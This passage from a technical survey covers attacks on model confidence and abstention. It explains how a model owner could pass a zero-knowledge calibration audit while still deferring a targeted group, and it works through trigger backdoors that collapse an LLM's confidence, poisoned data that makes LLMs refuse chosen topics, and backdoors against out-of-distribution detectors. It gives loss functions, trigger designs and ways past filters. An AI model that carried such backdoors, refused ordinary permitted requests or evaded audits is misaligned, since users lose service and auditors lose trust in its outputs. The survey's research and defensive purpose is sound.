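Confidential Guardian, the audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose, checks every bin. The auditor supplies a reference set of inputs with known labels. The owner wants to keep the model private, so the two sides use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit has four steps:

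1. The owner commits to a model, which means fixing its weights in a form that the auditor can't read and the owner can't later change.
2. For each reference input, the owner proves that the committed model produced a certain label and confidence, while keeping both hidden.
3. The protocol sorts the inputs into equally wide confidence bins and adds up the confidences and the correct answers in each bin, all still hidden.
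4. The owner proves whether every bin passes the test below, and the auditor learns only the overall result.

For a bin $B_m$ with $n_m$ inputs, the test is

$$\left| \sum_{i \in B_m} c_i - \sum_{i \in B_m} \hat{p}_i \right| \le \alpha\, n_m$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence, and $\alpha$ is a public tolerance. In other words, accuracy and mean confidence may differ by at most $\alpha$ in each bin. Anyone implementing the audit should use this inequality. A comment beside it in the algorithm by Rabanser and colleagues puts the absolute value inside the sum, and that version would fail nearly every honest model. For a perfectly calibrated model at confidence 0.7, it gives an error of 0.42.

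Secret tags stop the owner from changing a number during the audit. For each hidden value $x$, the owner holds a tag $M$, and the auditor holds two random keys, $K_x$ and $\Delta$, such that

$$M = K_x + \Delta \cdot x$$

To claim a different value $x'$, the owner would need the tag $M + \Delta(x' - x)$, which they can't compute without knowing $\Delta$. Adding two tags also gives a valid tag for the sum of the two values. Proving totals therefore takes little computation, which makes calibration error convenient for this kind of audit.

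The proof covers only the committed model's answers on the reference set. To show that it uses the same model for real applicants, the lender would also have to prove each applicant's score against the same commitment. The owner must commit before seeing the reference data, or they could build a model that behaves well on exactly those inputs. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that collecting data the owner has never seen may be expensive. They also describe a cheaper version in which the owner supplies the reference set, but it works only if the auditor trusts the owner to choose representative data.

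### Choosing the tolerance

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a tolerance of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03 for ECE, but their own results show that choosing one is difficult. At a tolerance of 0.03 on whole-set ECE, the Credit and Adult models would pass both before and after the attack and the other three would fail both times, so the audit would not distinguish an honest owner from a dishonest one on any of the five datasets.

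With a tolerance of 0.03, the test on individual bins would catch all five attacks, since the targeted bins have errors of 0.09 or more. But it would also fail at least three of the five clean models, because three have an ECE above 0.03. ECE is a weighted average of the bin errors, so each of those three must have at least one bin above 0.03. An auditor therefore needs a different tolerance for each kind of model. Rabanser and colleagues recommend first measuring how well calibrated ordinary models are on similar data, and allowing for sampling error.

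Sampling error is a serious problem in bins with few inputs. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, a bin at confidence 0.6 needs about 1,000 inputs before its measured error stays below 0.03 in 95% of audits. With 25 inputs, errors of 0.10 are common. A clean image classifier rarely gives a confidence as low as 0.2, so when a clean model is audited, the bin where the willows ended up might hold only a few images and fail by chance.

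A failed audit also doesn't show whether the owner lowered the model's confidence on purpose. Models can become underconfident by accident, and Rabanser and colleagues treat failure as grounds for further investigation. But a regulator may not need to prove intent. If a model is right about a group 94% of the time but reports a confidence of 0.6, the people in that group suffer the same delays whatever the cause, and the regulator could require the lender to correct the scores.

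### Reference data from the targeted group

The audit can't detect an attack on people who are missing from the reference set. Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted group from the set, and detection became steadily harder on all four real datasets.

The effect depends on the group's share of the bin. On Credit, the targeted bin had an error of 0.11, although the group's confidence was too low by about 0.34. If the other borrowers in the bin had accurate scores, the group made up about a third of it. Removing three-quarters of the group would then lower the bin's error to about 0.04, which many auditors would accept.

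In lending, an auditor may lack the repayment outcomes the audit needs, a difficulty that the experiments don't include. The auditor needs to know whether each person in the reference set repaid, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a lender has deferred a group for years, few people in that group will have a loan history with that lender. The auditor would need records from other lenders or from before the attack, and borrowers in those records may differ from current applicants.

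### The cost of an audit

Rabanser and colleagues ran both the owner's and the auditor's computations on one laptop, so the measured times leave out network delays. The times for image models are estimates. The totals below are the time per input multiplied by the number of inputs in each reference set.

| Data | Reference inputs | Time per input | Total time | Total data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
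| Gaussian | 420 | 0.033 seconds | 14 seconds | 0.2 GB |
| Credit | 9,000 | 0.42 seconds | 1 hour | 25 GB |
| Adult | 9,769 | 0.73 seconds | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 333 seconds | 18 days | 6 TB |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | under 333 seconds | up to 39 days | up to 13 TB |

This would be practical for a bank with a small credit model. For image models, Rabanser and colleagues propose splitting the work between machines or using fewer reference inputs.

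Using fewer inputs makes the result less reliable. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate calibration error. In the worst case, the estimation error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labelled examples, so halving it takes eight times as many. Cutting the CIFAR-100 reference set to 1,250 images would reduce the time to about five days but could double the estimation error. Wang also finds that miscalibration becomes undetectable when the sample contains about one model error or fewer.

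An auditor who already suspects a particular group can run the proof on its members alone and compare their average confidence with their accuracy. On Credit, this would take 21 seconds for 50 borrowers from the targeted group. Accuracy measured on 50 people has a typical error of about 3 points, which is small compared with a 34-point gap. Finding the targeted group is harder, because an owner can define it by many combinations of age, credit score and loan purpose.

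### An owner who plans for the audit

The experiments vary $\varepsilon$ and the make-up of the reference set, but they don't include an owner who designs the attack to pass the audit. An owner could do this by adapting the chosen-group attack from the earlier worked example. As it stands, that attack lowers the model's confidence to 0.60 on 100 safe inputs, although the model is right about 95 of them, so their bin has a calibration error of 0.35 and the model fails the audit.

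Suppose the owner instead gives those 100 inputs and the 200 doubtful ones, which scored 0.70, the same confidence of 0.783. The model is correct on 235 of the 300, or 78.3%, so their confidence matches their accuracy exactly. ECE is zero and every bin passes at any tolerance, but the system still defers the whole group because 0.783 is below its threshold of 0.8. Coverage and selective risk are also the same as in the original attack.

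Any test that compares confidence with accuracy bin by bin averages over everyone who shares a score, so the owner can pass it by hiding the group among people for whom the model's predictions are truly less certain. Checking the group alone would reveal the attack, since its accuracy is 95% and its confidence 78%. Training a real network to produce these scores would be less exact, but the owner could use Mirage with a target of about 0.78 for the group and slightly raise the confidence on the uncertain inputs.

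### Proving how the owner trained the model

More ambitiously, the owner could prove that they trained the model honestly. *Confidential Guardian* rejects this as infeasible except for simple models, though Rabanser's thesis proposes it as a long-term goal. Such a proof could rule out a hidden Mirage term by certifying the loss, the settings and the whole course of training. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes existing proofs of training, which show, without revealing the model or the data, that an owner correctly trained the model on a committed dataset.

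Research has continued on other cryptographic audits. Two of the researchers behind Confidential Guardian co-wrote *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a 2025 conference paper. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines gaps in the assumptions behind such audits. It aims for a design in which any model that passes must have the certified property, such as fairness or accuracy, even when the owner is a powerful adversary. No published study seems to have tested Mirage independently or tried to defeat the calibration audit.

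Even with a proof of training, an owner could flip some of the chosen group's labels, commit to the altered data and then train with ordinary cross-entropy. The proof would be valid because the owner did train correctly on that dataset. To detect this, the auditor would also have to check a sample of the training labels against independent records.

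## A hidden trigger that makes a language model unsure

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions works much like a classifier. It gives each answer letter a probability, and a system can accept the most probable letter or defer the question when that probability is low. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor that makes the probability collapse whenever the prompt contains a trigger. This is an early result on open models of the time, and they believe it was the first backdoor attack on a language model's confidence. (It is separate from the 2023 attack by another Zeng mentioned earlier.)

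The attacker fine-tunes a clean model with a modified loss and then passes it on, for instance as a download. The attacker controls the fine-tuning data and the loss but doesn't need to know anything about the original training. Zeng and colleagues used 2,000 questions, 500 from each of four general datasets, and put the trigger in half of them. Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above".

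### Two loss terms

Let $p_k$ be the model's probability for option $k$ out of $K$, and $y$ the answer the attacker wants to preserve. For a triggered question, the loss is

$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \ln \frac{1/K}{p_k} \;-\; \ln p_y$$

The sum is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's probabilities, and it is lowest when every option has probability $1/K$. The other term is ordinary cross-entropy, which is lowest when $y$ has probability 1. The attacker balances the two with the weight $\lambda$. Minimising the whole loss gives

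$$p_y = \frac{1}{1+\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{K(1+\lambda)}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda}{K(1+\lambda)} \text{ for every other option}$$

The preserved answer therefore leads each of the others by $1/(1+\lambda)$. With six options and $\lambda = 9$, it gets a probability of 0.25 and each of the others gets 0.15. Mirage uses the same target, with $\varepsilon = 1/(1+\lambda)$. On questions without the trigger, only the cross-entropy term applies, so the model should keep answering with its usual confidence.

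The paper's notation doesn't make clear whether the cross-entropy term also covers triggered questions. If it doesn't, the ideal model gives all six options the same probability on those questions, and its answer is random. According to an appendix, the code avoids this tie by using a single KL loss whose target gives one option slightly more probability than each of the others. Zeng and colleagues describe that option as the correct answer there, but elsewhere they say they train on the model's own original answers. These differ on every question the clean model gets wrong, so an attack that favours correct answers would change some predicted labels by design.

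An attacker could flatten the probabilities without a special loss, because ordinary cross-entropy has the same minimum if they keep the original answer on a tenth of the triggered questions and pick a random option for the rest. Someone who only supplies fine-tuning data could therefore attempt the same attack, although Zeng and colleagues don't test this.

The target is equally flat for every triggered question, so the model's confidence no longer separates easy questions from hard ones. As with the chosen-group attack, moving the threshold can't fix this.

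### Three kinds of trigger

Zeng and colleagues tried three triggers:

- The text trigger is a short fixed string between the options and the cue that asks for the answer.
- The syntactic trigger is a small change in how that cue is phrased.
- The style trigger is a rewrite of the instructions before the question in an archaic literary style, which GPT-4 produced.

An attacker must get the trigger into the prompt, but in many systems the operator writes the parts where it would go in advance. A syntactic trigger made of ordinary words could also go off by accident. An operator whose template happened to contain it would see low confidence on every question and might conclude that the model was just unsure.

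### Results on four models

Zeng and colleagues tested the attacked models on summarisation questions from a fifth dataset, and on biomedical questions with four options. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the trigger raised the model's uncertainty. The table gives their results for the text trigger, listing accuracy without the trigger first and then with it.

| Model | Success, general | Accuracy, general | Success, biomedical | Accuracy, biomedical |
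|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 60.0%, 53.2% | 98.7% | 63.8%, 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 62.6%, 64.2% | 100% | 62.8%, 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 74.6%, 63.4% | 57.2% | 46.5%, 44.4% |
| Yi-34B | 97.2% | 73.8%, 76.8% | 93.5% | 60.9%, 57.3% |

The syntactic and style triggers succeeded on 93.6% to 100% of general questions. When the models were also prompted to reason step by step, the text trigger's success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral-7B but stayed above 95% for the other models.

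The attack needs little data. On Qwen2-7B, its success levelled off after about 1,000 training steps, or half a pass through the 2,000 questions. By then the model had been trained on about 500 triggered examples.

### Did the answers stay the same?

The attack must have changed some of the models' top answers, although Zeng and colleagues present it as leaving them unchanged, citing accuracy as evidence. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 11.2 points with the text trigger, so its answer changed on at least 11.2% of the general questions. The share could be as high as 62%, the sum of its error rates with and without the trigger. Qwen2-7B changed at least 14.8% of its biomedical answers.

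Such changes are unsurprising when the intended lead is so small. If the model is meant to give one option a probability of 0.25 and the others 0.15 each, a modest fitting error can put the wrong option on top. The other two triggers changed accuracy much less, by at most 2 points on any model.

As with the federated attack, a count of changed labels would show whether the predictions stay the same. Rewording a prompt can change some of a clean model's answers too, so the baseline should be how many of the original model's answers change when the trigger is added to the same questions. Zeng and colleagues don't report this.

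Preserving the top answer keeps the output unchanged only if the system always picks the most probable option. Many language-model systems instead sample from the probabilities. With the probabilities above, a sampled answer would match the top option only a quarter of the time, so users would notice errors as well as low confidence.

### What a 100% success rate means

Zeng and colleagues measure uncertainty in two ways. One is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which ranges from 0 when one option has all the probability to $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ when six options are equally likely. The other is the size of the answer set from conformal prediction, a method that returns enough options to include the right one with a chosen probability. Under each measure, an attack counts as successful if the value rises at all, and they report the lower of the two success rates.

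Suppose the clean model gives its top option 0.95:

| Top option | Each of the other five | Entropy | Counts as success by entropy | Deferred at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (no trigger) | 0.010 | 0.28 | | No |
| 0.94 | 0.012 | 0.32 | Yes | No |
| 0.25 | 0.150 | 1.77 | Yes | Yes |

A drop of one percentage point in confidence counts the same as a collapse. Measured by entropy alone, even a harmless rewording would count as a success about half the time, because it would raise entropy about as often as it lowered it. The chance level for set size is lower, since many sets wouldn't change.

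This makes Mistral-7B's 57.2% on biomedical questions hard to interpret. The attack may barely have transferred, or the model, which was only 46.5% accurate on these questions, may already have been so unsure that many of its answer sets could not grow. The size of the shift matters more than how often it occurs. Zeng and colleagues chart average uncertainty before and after the attack for three models, but they don't report calibration error. They also don't report how many questions would fall below a threshold, which an operator who defers uncertain questions would need to know.

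### Three defences on one model

Zeng and colleagues tried to remove the text trigger's effect from Mistral-7B in three ways.

| Defence | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 new clean questions | 100% |
| Filtering the input with ONION | 98% |
| Pruning a fifth of the weights | 76.8% |

Clean fine-tuning probably fails because none of the new questions contain the trigger, so nothing in them trains the model to respond differently to it. ONION uses a second language model to delete words that make a prompt read less naturally. It did little even against the text trigger, and triggers made of ordinary phrasing would presumably be even harder to filter. Pruning set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero.

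The defences may also have worked better than the table suggests, because a defence that removed 95% of the rise in entropy on every question would still leave the success rate by entropy at 100%. Average confidence before and after each defence would show whether they did.

### Reading confidence from free text

Most people use language models to write text rather than to answer multiple-choice questions, and in free text the attack has no single probability to flatten. Zeng and colleagues consider this a major obstacle to extending the attack. Systems estimate a model's confidence in free text in three main ways.

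Token probabilities are a language model's closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Long answers therefore look less certain. At 0.95 per token, a five-token answer has probability 0.77 and a twenty-token answer 0.36. Averaging the log-probabilities over the answer's length corrects for this. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that the same meaning can also be worded in many ways. A model that is sure of a fact may still divide its probability among several wordings.

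Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares three versions: one number alongside the answer, a probability for each of two candidate answers, and a full set of probabilities that must add up to 1. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other methods, which infer confidence from hedging words. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), stated numbers can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models fine-tuned on human feedback, because that tuning may damage the token probabilities' calibration.

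One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how many answers match. If nine of ten match, the confidence is 0.9. For longer answers, a second model can group the ones that mean the same thing. This method assigns high confidence to a wrong answer if the model keeps repeating it. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its false answers on a reading test.

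Many commercial services don't expose token probabilities, so operators often have only the model's text. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, compared text-only methods on four recent reasoning models, including a commercial one. Asking for a confidence score, or rephrasing the question between samples, was rarely distinguishable from repeating the question.

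### Attacks on stated and sampled confidence

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a training-time attack on a language model's stated confidence or on the agreement between its sampled answers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) poisons language models during further training, but it shifts probability from true answers to false ones until the answers flip.

The closest attack on stated confidence alters prompts after training. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) used typos, synonyms and strings of added words to lower the confidence a model states. One method builds strings from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty and evolves them over many generations, keeping those that lower stated confidence most. The resulting string works on many questions. The attacks cut average stated confidence by up to 30%, but they also changed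 many answers, including, in the worst case, every answer that had been correct.

A model's stated confidence may be the easiest signal to poison through data alone, because it is part of the text. An attacker who supplies fine-tuning examples could write "60%" where a clean example would have "95%" and leave the answer unchanged. This would require no special loss function. It is an open question whether the trained model would also keep its answers, since fine-tuning on one part of a response can affect the rest.

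Poisoning could also work where developers train a model to state its confidence, using a record of which answers were right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes the usual method, which minimises the squared difference between the stated confidence and a mark of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The average error is smallest when the stated confidence equals the average mark, so flipping a tenth of the marks would lower it from 95% to 86%, just as flipped labels do in an ordinary classifier.

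Training can also change how much a model's sampled answers agree. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* builds pairs of answer sets and trains the model to prefer the varied set to the repetitive one, so that its false answers disagree more often and are easier to detect. An attacker could reverse this preference, which would probably make the model repeat its mistakes more consistently and look confident in them.

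Text that a model reads while in use can instead change its answer while confidence stays high. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted false comments on web pages, which cut one decision model's accuracy from 94.8% to 36.8% but its mean confidence only from 93.0% to 83.4%. A master's thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, found that poisoned documents had a similar effect on a system that answers questions about building rules. Accuracy fell by 21.6 points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. Neither attack takes place during training, and both change the output. In *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), however, false statements in the prompt raised measured uncertainty.

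### Training a model to refuse

A language model can also abstain by refusing to answer, without any score or threshold. Refusal is learned, so training data can distort it directly. A refusal changes the output, but its effect on the user is the same as when a system defers their question.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, did this by altering only data. In their refusal task, the trigger is the topic of the request. The attacker pairs flat refusals with harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drug use. The rest of the dataset teaches the model to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Developers have a reason to use the dataset because it raises their models' scores on FalseReject, a benchmark for that skill.

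With 2% of the examples poisoned, Qwen2.5-3B refused 82% to 94% of new requests on the chosen topics, and Gemma 3 4B refused 97% to 100%, across five scenarios for how the poisoned data reaches training. Benchmark scores rose by 15 to 37 points over a model trained on the same amount of data without the supplied examples. If the chosen topics made up 2% of a benchmark, refusing all of them would lower the score by about 2 points, a drop that gains of this size would easily hide. As in the chosen-group attack, the average improves while one group loses service.

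Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, on small models. The attack was also much weaker when they poisoned preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Its success rate was then at most 30% across their tasks.

Standard filters missed the poisoned refusals because they flag high values on measures where the poisoned examples scored low. One filter flags text that is improbable under GPT-2, but the poisoned requests were more probable than the clean ones, and it caught none of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. Another flags examples on which a partly trained model has high loss, but the poisoned examples had lower loss than nearly all clean ones, perhaps because short refusals are easy to learn. Flagging unusually low loss would have separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly in this test, and Wu and colleagues suggest that reversing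 the filters may help. An attacker who knew of such a check could vary the refusals to make them harder to learn.

Rewriting the data is not an effective defense when the trigger is a topic. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase poisoned questions from their multiple-choice task. This removed rare-word triggers every time, but a topic trigger survived in at least 99.6% of cases. Paraphrasing prompts before they reach a model might therefore stop a fixed string like Zeng and colleagues' text trigger, but it can't remove a question's topic.

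An attacker with more access can release a model that behaves normally until a user fine-tunes it, which activates the hidden behaviour. When *Watch your steps* (2025) tested this with excessive refusal, refusals at least doubled after fine-tuning on some datasets, but fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, didn't activate them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found refusal backdoors harder to suppress than others, probably because they reuse the mechanisms by which a model refuses harmful requests.

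A change in how often a model abstains is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary training causes such changes too. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common stage of training, made a model worse at recognising questions it should decline. Tracing the behaviour to its source would be more informative. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) links abstention to individual fine-tuning examples and compares the effects of deleting them, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses. Such a method could help a defender find the examples behind a suspicious refusal, but it could also help an attacker choose which examples to alter.

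## Backdoors against out-of-distribution detection

A classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, even when none of them fits. A skin-lesion model shown a photograph of a dog will still classify it as a type of lesion. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is supposed to catch such inputs. A detector scores how similar each input is to the training data, and the system rejects inputs that score below a threshold. An attacker who corrupts this score can make the system accept unfamiliar inputs or reject familiar ones without changing the classifier's accuracy.

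### Three scores for familiarity

The simplest detector reuses the model's confidence, which the OOD literature calls the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) gives the rule as accepting an input when

$$\max_k p_k > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. This works to the extent that models are less sure about inputs unlike their training data.

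Energy uses the logits instead:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Lower energy means a more familiar input, so $-E$ rises with familiarity. Unlike softmax confidence, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (8, 7, 6) both give a confidence of 0.67, but their values of $-E$ are 2.41 and 8.41.

Distance scores ignore the logits. The last layer of a network computes the logits from a list of numbers called features, written $\phi(x)$. The detector stores the average features $\mu_k$ of the training examples in each class and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average:

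$$d(x) = \min_k \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert$$

Some versions rescale each direction by how much the training features vary along it (the Mahalanobis distance), and others measure the distance to the nearest training example.

Suppose a three-class model has class averages at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6) in feature space. A familiar input has features (1, 0) and an unfamiliar one has features (3, 3). The last column shows the unfamiliar input with all the model's logits tripled.

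| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input | Accept if | Unfamiliar input after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 1, 0) | (1.5, 1, 0) | | (4.5, 3, 0) |
| MSP | 0.94 | 0.55 | above 0.8 | 0.81 |
| $-E$ | 4.07 | 2.10 | above 3 | 4.71 |
| Distance | 1.00 | 4.24 | below 2 | 4.24 |

The clean model rejects the unfamiliar input by all three scores. After the tripling, only the distance detector still rejects it.

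### What accuracy leaves out

The AUROC in the earlier worked example compared correct predictions with mistakes. For OOD detection, it is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. It is 1 for perfect detection, 0.5 for guessing and 0 when every unfamiliar input scores higher than every familiar one. If three familiar inputs score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.70 and 0.50, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83.

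Classification accuracy can't measure out-of-distribution detection, because an ordinary test set contains only the known classes. Suppose someone alters a model so that every unfamiliar image gets a confidence of 0.99 and familiar images get the same outputs as before. Accuracy, ECE and signed ECE all stay the same, even though the detector no longer works. An operator who checks calibration on ordinary test data would catch a global shift in confidence like the one in the federated attack, but would miss this change.

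### Which scores depend on calibration

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the model's confidence, so anything that rescales confidence changes it, and the energy score changes too. Purely rescaling the logits does not change distance scores, because they use features computed before the logits. An operator worried about an attack on temperature could therefore switch to a distance score or reset the detection threshold, which works whenever the distortion preserves the ranking of inputs.

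Rescaling the logits can change how inputs rank, even by energy. An input with logits (3, 3, 3) has a $-E$ of 4.10, and one with logits (3.9, 0, 0) has a $-E$ of 3.94. Doubling the logits changes these values to 7.10 and 7.80, which reverses the order.

Adding the same number to all of an input's logits raises the negative energy $-E$ by that number but leaves every probability unchanged, so the label and confidence stay the same. The cross-entropy loss doesn't change either, so training doesn't discourage such a shift. An attacker who controls training could therefore raise $-E$ for chosen inputs without changing any statistic computed from the model's probabilities, including calibration error.

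A distance score can also fail while the probabilities stay fixed. The last layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features, so with ten classes, features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Moving a familiar input's features far along one of these directions makes the input look unfamiliar without changing its label or confidence. Making an unfamiliar input look familiar without changing its confidence is harder, because features close to a class average must produce logits close to those of that average, so the model's prediction usually becomes confident as well.

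An attacker can also target the stored averages. Corrupting only the reference features changes the detector but not the classifier, so every predicted label stays the same. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) sets up a similar attack on detectors that learn what normal operation looks like. The attacker adds malicious samples to the normal training data, either at random or by choosing those closest to the clean average. With a budget of 10% of the original data, the injected samples make up 9.09% of the final set.

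The effect of such an injection depends on the detector. If the injected samples make up 9.09% of the data and all lie 10 units from the average in the same direction, they move the average by only 0.9 units. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training example is much more vulnerable, because a single injected example makes nearby inputs look in-distribution.

### Triggers that cross the boundary

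Most backdoors target the boundary between two known classes. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes two common attacks. BadNets puts a small patch on training images, and Blended mixes a faint pattern into them. Such a trigger might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Both signs are known classes, so the OOD detector is unlikely to flag the image. Inputs without the trigger keep their usual scores.

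Taghavi, Mirzaei and colleagues argued in December 2024 that ordinary backdoors hardly affect OOD detection. They proposed BATOD, which targets the boundary between the known classes and everything else. It uses two kinds of trigger: one makes familiar inputs look unfamiliar, and the other does the reverse. In a self-driving car, the first could cause a needless stop at an ordinary sign, and the second could prevent the system from flagging an unfamiliar object in the road. They tested BATOD on several datasets, including driving data, and report that it beats other attacks by a margin of 40%. They also tested it on open-set recognition, where the unfamiliar inputs come from classes the model never learned.

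A backdoored model's AUROC means little unless we know which test inputs carry a trigger. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on clean inputs, and a trigger makes an unfamiliar input score like a typical familiar one. If every unfamiliar test input carries the trigger, AUROC falls to 0.50. If 1% of them do, it falls to 0.9455. If none do, it stays at 0.95, which is the figure an operator testing with clean images sees.

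An attacker who can only edit training data could plausibly plant both kinds of trigger. To make unfamiliar inputs look familiar, the attacker would stamp a trigger on unfamiliar images and add them to the training set with labels from the existing classes. If each image gets the label a clean model already gives it, the predicted labels for these inputs should stay the same and only the confidence should rise. To make familiar inputs look unfamiliar, the attacker would stamp a different trigger on familiar images and randomise most of their labels, as in the data-only version of the language-model backdoor. Small fitting errors could again change the predicted label.

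These examples act on the probabilities, so they should work most directly against MSP. They would probably also work against energy and distance scores, because a network usually produces a confident prediction by moving the features and raising a logit, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

Ordinary backdoors may still affect how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* proposes TRODO, a scanner that makes small adversarial changes to unfamiliar images to find "blind spots", where a backdoored model misclassifies unfamiliar inputs as familiar. This is compatible with the argument behind BATOD, since a model can score well on unaltered outliers even when small changes push them across the boundary unusually easily. But it does suggest that the two boundaries are less separate than the argument implies.

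### An undeclared class with no trigger

An attacker can also use mislabelled training data alone, without a pattern, to teach the model that a whole unfamiliar class belongs to a known one. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) calls this a latent-class attack and suggests that it could get intruders past an access-control system.

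On CIFAR-10, they treated one of the ten classes as undeclared and relabelled all its training images as one of the other nine. They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of classes, producing one attacked model for each, and repeated the experiment on ten classes from TinyImageNet.

| Data | Accuracy on known classes, clean model | Accuracy on known classes, attacked model | New images of the hidden class given the target label |
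|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| TinyImageNet subset | 74.0% | 72.6% | 77.2% |

A clean model must also give each hidden-class input one of its labels. Averaged over the nine possible targets, it would choose the target class one time in nine (11%). The attacked models recognise the hidden class about as reliably as the declared ones, so they have apparently learned it as an ordinary part of the target class. This probably makes their confidence on it high, but Yang and colleagues measured only the label and ran no OOD detector.

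The attack uses a lot of poison, adding 5,000 images to 45,000 clean ones. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so half the images labelled as the target class are mislabelled. Anyone who looked through a few dozen of those images would notice. The experiments don't show how well the attack works with less poison.

Yang and colleagues propose a defence that assumes the operator has only the finished model and 30 clean images per class. It searches for an artificial input that the model classifies confidently even though the input's features point away from those of every known class. The search starts from 64 random points, and the defence flags the model if the best result falls below a cutoff. The AUC for separating attacked models from clean ones was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet, where a detection counted only if it also named the right target class. Two standard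 backdoor detectors scored between 0.36 and 0.60.

Each AUC is a rough estimate because it uses only ten clean models. The method assumes that a clean model has no confident region away from its known classes, but the weaker TinyImageNet result suggests that some clean models have one.

A model provider could attack in the same way. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) considers a provider who hides data from an unfamiliar distribution inside a class. The authority checking the model doesn't know which distribution to look for. Poisoning a single class is the worst case for the paper's detector, because the remaining classes are trained on clean data.

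### Poisoned auxiliary outliers

Many detectors improve by training on examples of what they should reject. In outlier exposure, the developer collects an auxiliary set of unfamiliar images and trains the model to give them flat probabilities. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\left[-\ln p_y\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{auxiliary}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k\right]$$

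where $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary images count. These images need no labels, and developers collect them in bulk from sources they can't check by hand, so an attacker may find them easier to reach than the labelled data.

Suppose the attacker slips familiar images into the auxiliary set. Take some kind of familiar input that makes up a share $a$ of the labelled data and $b$ of the auxiliary data, and let $w = \lambda b / a$. If label $k$ has frequency $q_k$ for that kind of input, the ideal model gives

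$$p_k = \frac{q_k + w/K}{1 + w}$$

The classes keep their order, so the predicted label stays the same while confidence shrinks towards $1/K$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, a group that forms 1% of both datasets has $w = 0.5$, and its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.67. The attacker changes no labels and supplies 1% of the auxiliary images. To cause the same drop by flipping labels, an attacker would have to flip about 30% of the group's labels.

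No published study seems to have tried this on purpose, but Fukuda and Aizawa measured what happens when familiar images get in by accident. They took a network already trained on CIFAR images, continued training it with outlier exposure, and scored six sets of unfamiliar images by energy. The table gives the average AUROC over the six sets. "Taylor" is their variant of the loss.

| Familiar images in the auxiliary set | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, Taylor | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, Taylor |
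|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.900 | 0.916 |
| 10% | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
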